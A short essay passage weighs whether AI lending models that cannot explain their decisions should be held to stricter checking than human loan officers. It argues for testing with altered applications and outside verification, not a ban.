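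If people's explanations are unreliable, that is as much a reason to check them more carefully as to check machines less. Machines are also often easier to check, because a lender can rerun a program but cannot rerun a loan officer's decision. Requiring more checks where checking is easier is not a double standard, particularly when one program may decide every application a bank receives, so that a single bad factor affects all of them.

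The argument is much stronger against a ban on machines that cannot explain their decisions. Suppose an unreadable model makes fewer mistakes than a lender's officers, and tests with altered applications show that its decisions depend less on race than theirs do. Banning the model because it cannot be faithfully explained would send applicants back to officers who make worse decisions and whose explanations may be no more faithful. But this defence depends on the test results, so the lender has to run the tests and let others check them. Norvig's second system, which is trained to produce explanations, could not provide that evidence, however well written its explanations were.
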